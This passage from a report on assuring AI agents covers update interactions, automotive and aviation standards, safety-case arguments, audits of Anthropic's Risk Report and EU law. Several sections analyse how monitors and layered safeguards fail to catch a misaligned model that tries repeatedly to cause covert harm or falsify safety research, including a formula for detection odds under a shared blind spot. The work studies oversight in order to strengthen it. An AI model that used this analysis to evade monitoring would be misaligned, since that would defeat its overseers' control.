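Operators also need to detect changes they did not make, such as the unannounced switch of judge in Yang's experiment. Logging the model name returned with each call would catch many of these.

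An operator cannot fully test an agent after each new memory if the agent adds dozens a day. The operator could instead test the whole agent at regular intervals and rely on gates between tests. Memories, prompts and tools may combine in millions of ways, but only a few kinds of action, such as paying a supplier or deleting a file, can do serious damage. Gates on those actions work for every combination, as long as the agent cannot change the gates' rules, such as the list of approved suppliers. The operator can then focus the remaining tests on harm the gates do not prevent, such as paying the right supplier the wrong amount.

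### How often do interactions cause harm in practice?

Nobody knows how often interactions between updates cause harm in deployed agents. *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* concluded that, even for ordinary software, researchers knew too little about which interactions occur in real systems. It proposed classifying interactions by visibility and by order, which is the number of features needed to produce the interaction.

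Companies that run agents could start by replaying each of their own incidents several times, undoing one recent update at a time. If undoing either of two updates alone prevents the harm, both were needed to cause it. Investigators should also record whether any test before release had exercised the two updates together.

Incidents reveal only the harm that somebody noticed, so researchers should also sample pairs of updates from agents in use and run each of the four configurations many times. If h₀₀ is the rate of harm with neither update, h₁₀ and h₀₁ the rates with one, and h₁₁ the rate with both, the interaction adds:

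h₁₁ − h₁₀ − h₀₁ + h₀₀

Suppose 1% of runs cause harm with neither update, 2% with either one alone, and 9% with both. If the updates only added their separate risks, the rate with both would be 3%, so the interaction adds six percentage points. Repeated runs of each configuration can distinguish this interaction from an agent that sometimes misbehaves regardless of the updates, which a single run of each cannot do.

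If most harmful incidents came from a single update, companies could rely more on testing updates separately. If most required two or more updates that release tests had already used together, companies would need better ways to detect harm during those tests. But if the tests had rarely used those updates together, companies would need more varied test requests, and checks on combinations while the agent works.

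## How do safety cases, standards and auditors use component evidence?

Carmakers and aircraft builders buy many components from suppliers who cannot know every product that will contain them. Both industries have therefore had to decide how much to rely on a component's test results in a system its supplier has never seen, and who must check that the results still apply.

### Parts built for an unknown car

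ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, uses the term "safety element out of context" for a part that isn't developed for a particular vehicle. A typical example is a microcontroller that a chip company sells to many carmakers. The company makes assumptions about which safety requirements the chip will have to meet and what the rest of the car will provide. It develops and tests the chip against those assumptions and lists them in a safety manual.

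Whoever builds the chip into a vehicle must then check each assumption against the actual design. For example, one assumption in the manual might be that a separate circuit will restart the chip within 10 milliseconds if it freezes. If the car's circuit takes 50 milliseconds, the chip's test results no longer support a claim about the brakes. The carmaker can change the circuit, ask for a different chip, or show that the delay does no harm. This arrangement amounts to a contract between components. A similar check could have stopped the reuse of Ariane 4's guidance software in Ariane 5, if someone had written down how much horizontal speed the software could handle.

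ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers may replace one grade D requirement with two grade B requirements on redundant components, but only if they show that the components are sufficiently independent. To show this, they look for shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply or software library, and for ways a fault in one component could spread to the other.

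This analysis examines the design and does not require measuring how often both components fail together. That is reasonable for a shared power supply, which engineers can find on a wiring diagram, but less reassuring for language models. Yang's judges came from different companies and had no obvious part in common, but they missed many of the same harmful actions.

### Accepting an aircraft computer in stages

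Aviation regulators certify whole aircraft, engines and propellers, and do not normally certify software by itself. But modern aircraft run many functions on shared computers, and a supplier would like to reuse the evidence for one computer in several aircraft. DO-297, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2005, makes this possible by dividing the work into six tasks:

1. Accept a module, such as a processor with its operating system.
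2. Accept an application that will run on it.
3. Accept the assembled computer system outside the aircraft.
4. Integrate the system into the aircraft and test it there.
5. Handle changes to modules or applications.
6. Reuse accepted modules or applications in another system.

A regulator can give credit for each task, and later projects can reuse that credit if they stay within the conditions under which the supplier showed that the module works. The system integrator must check those conditions when assembling the computer, and the company applying for the aircraft's certificate remains responsible for the installed system.

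Some problems appear only at the third task. For example, three applications that need 40%, 35% and 30% of a processor's time can each pass alone, but together they need 105%. The operating system must also prevent each application from overwriting another's memory or using its processor time.

John Rushby, the computer scientist who later analysed two-channel systems with Littlewood, set out in *Modular Certification* (2002) what the evidence about a component would have to show. Ordinary contracts describe what a component does when its surroundings behave normally. Rushby added a second set of assumptions and guarantees for when something has failed, and required engineers to verify three properties:

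- **Safe function:** the component does nothing dangerous, even if its surroundings fail in the ways it has to allow for.
- **True guarantees:** the component delivers what it promises when its assumptions hold.
- **Controlled failure:** if the component itself fails, the effects on other components are no worse than they were designed to handle.

Suppose the accounts agent's payment gate reads approved suppliers from a directory. The gate has safe function if it refuses payments when the directory is unavailable, true guarantees if it allows payments only to listed suppliers when the directory works, and controlled failure if a crash stops payments instead of letting them through unchecked. The gate's vendor could provide evidence for all three, but the integrator would still have to check the gate's assumptions against the directory's guarantees and make sure that no payment can bypass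 the gate.

### Separate arguments for a learned component and its system

A supplier can test a chip against a precise specification, but the requirements for a neural network depend heavily on where people will use it. Researchers at the University of York therefore developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which produces a safety argument for the learned component, and a complementary method, SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), for the whole system.

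SACE starts with the operating context and the situations in which the system could cause harm. Engineers derive safety requirements for the system and divide them among its components. They must also consider what the system will do outside the conditions they designed it for. AMLAS takes the requirements for a learned component through six stages: scope, detailed requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. In the last stage, engineers integrate the component and test it in the system.

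One of York's examples is a car that must detect pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. This is enough for a car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, because it needs 40 metres to stop and has half a second to react. A heavier vehicle at the same speed that brakes at only 4 metres per second squared needs all 50 metres and has no time to react, so the same detector, with the same test results, would be inadequate. Applying AMLAS will not reveal this unless someone has recalculated the requirement for the new vehicle as part of the system-level analysis.

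ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in cars. Engineers following it derive an AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle system around it and build an assurance argument for the component. The specification is provisional, and ISO has to review it within three years. An earlier standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera failing to recognise an unusual object.

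Aviation has moved more slowly. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE began work in 2019 on ARP6983/ED-324, a joint process for certifying aircraft systems that contain machine learning. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, published its first proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and invited comments.

These methods suit a detector better than a chatbot. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, observes that existing assurance work mostly covers classifiers and perception models. Zhou proposes separate tests for a language model's guardrails, for the software that manages its prompts and searches, and for the surrounding application. Updates to the model, a prompt or the searched documents can change the product's behaviour even when its own code stays the same, so Zhou also recommends regression tests and monitoring.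 In regulated fields, a large enough change may require a new assessment.

### Two common arguments and their missing steps

Developers of frontier AI have borrowed the safety case from these industries. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and classifies the arguments that connect evidence to safety claims. Two of its categories combine evidence about components.

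A layered argument divides the claim among parts of the system. In Lee and colleagues' example, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Data validation meets its acceptance criteria.
2. The model's robustness meets its acceptance criteria.
3. Human oversight meets its acceptance criteria.
4. Together, the three layers make the system safe.

Component tests can support the first three steps. The fourth assumes that the criteria are compatible and cover everything that matters, including how the layers affect each other. For example, the reviewers may have met their criteria when handling ten cases an hour, while the model sends them a hundred. Each layer in this example "independently" meets its criteria in the sense that it passes its own test, but the layers' failures may still be correlated.

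A barrier argument relies on one safeguard to catch what another misses:

1. An automated filter blocks most harmful content.
2. If the filter fails, human reviewers provide a second barrier.
3. Harm is therefore unlikely to pass both.

The gap between the second and third steps is the assumption that the two barriers fail independently, so that reviewers catch the same share of the cases the filter misses as they do of all cases. In Anthropic's test, human reviewers refused about 14% of all the dangerous commands, but only 5% of those the classifier had allowed. Developers can fill this gap by testing the second barrier on the cases the first one misses.

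Lee and colleagues define both kinds of argument as showing that "independent" layers or safeguards exist, but their review found that many safety cases don't specify whether the evidence itself is independent. Many also compare a system with a baseline without establishing that the baseline is safe. At most 10% of the studies linked safety claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment. This omission is serious when a company can't control its supplier's updates to a language model, because after an update the safety case may no longer describe the system in use.

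### Is a frontier safety case too late?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a broader criticism of the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed since 2024. Proposals for frontier AI mostly justify a decision to deploy a model that already exists, whereas engineers in established industries begin a safety case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues give the comparison of aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because test aircraft did not crash.

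They also object to dividing the argument into separate cases for stages such as pretraining. Decisions in one stage affect the risks in another, so separate cases can fail to cover the system as a whole. In one published template, the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those results are sufficient. A safety case like this can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision someone has already made.

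The criticism of late safety cases is strong for rare failures, because no practical amount of testing before release can rule them out. But evidence from development may be less useful for AI than for aircraft. Aircraft engineers can usually calculate how a thicker wing spar affects a wing's strength, but AI developers often cannot predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour.

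The objection to separate cases does not rule out component evidence. Habli helped develop AMLAS and SACE, which also separate a component's argument from its system's, but both begin with a system analysis that determines what must be shown about the component. A pretraining safety case could work the same way if developers used a system-level argument to define what pretraining had to achieve and checked the result against the later stages.

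### An auditor examines Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains one of the most detailed arguments of this kind from a frontier developer. Its section on misalignment covers whether a model with access to an organisation's systems could tamper with them in ways that lead to catastrophe, for example by falsifying safety research. The first of the argument's eight main claims is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade oversight deliberately. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophic harm.

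These claims are not independent evidence. Anthropic has not observed severe, pervasive misalignment in its earlier models, but this is reassuring only if those models could not have hidden it. If the first claim is wrong, the evidence for several others is weaker too.

One part of the argument for safeguards has four steps. A model that tried to cause harm inside Anthropic would probably try many times, many of its attempts would occur where Anthropic monitors activity, the monitoring would detect at least one, and Anthropic would then act in time. If a share m of attempts occur in monitored places, and the monitor independently detects each of those with probability d, the chance that it misses all n attempts is:

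P(no detection) = (1 − md)ⁿ

Suppose that 80% of attempts are in monitored places and the monitor detects 10% of those. With 50 attempts, the chance of missing all of them is about 1.5%. But if there is a 20% chance that the monitor cannot recognise this kind of attempt, the chance of missing all 50 rises to about 21%, and further attempts cannot bring it below 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show why repeated attempts help only if the monitor does not have the same blind spot each time.

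*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks. The reviewers' best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

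An argument from limited capabilities does not require safeguards to work together, but it stops working when the models improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. As capabilities grow, the claim that risk is low will have to rely more on the safeguards, the part of the argument that METR found less convincing.

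A safeguard can also be missing without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, highlights Anthropic's disclosure of an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks. A safety case that relied on those classifiers would have been wrong throughout those months, however well they had performed in tests. Auditors therefore need operating records as well as test results.

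### How much an auditor can see

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic gave METR researchers much wider access to its internal systems in October. This should let them examine more than the company's own account of its safeguards.

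Better access for auditors doesn't necessarily give outsiders more evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Readers therefore have to rely partly on METR's judgement, whereas a carmaker can check the assumptions made for a chip by reading its safety manual.

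A more basic obstacle, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that AI companies rarely make structured, standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A claim like "Our safeguards provide defence in depth" is hard to audit. A company could instead claim that, on a stated set of cases, its monitor detects at least half of the harmful actions that its blocking classifier misses. Testing that claim would give an auditor evidence about how the two components work together.

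### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that sells it under its own name. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and safety functions in certain regulated products. The provider must test the system before selling it, using measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and must document how the system's software components feed into one another. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with people or other systems.

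A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information, technical access and assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose AI models. Separately, since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have generally had to document their models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them.

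The high-risk duties are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, an agent that pays a company's suppliers would probably not count as high-risk, because paying invoices is not one of the listed uses.

The EU AI Act requires someone to test the finished high-risk system, and this testing covers some of the interactions between its components. The Act does not specify which combinations to test or require a measurement of how often safeguards all miss the same problem. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A routine update may not count as substantial if the provider planned for it in the original assessment, but two such updates could still be unsafe together.

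Liability gives companies another reason to look for dangerous interactions. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Courts assessing whether a product was defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer that built it into a product. The directive therefore makes failing to test a foreseeable combination more costly, though it doesn't require any particular test.

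The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know what the standards will contain. Hiring an auditor does not ensure that anyone tests the safeguards together, but the January standards could require such tests.
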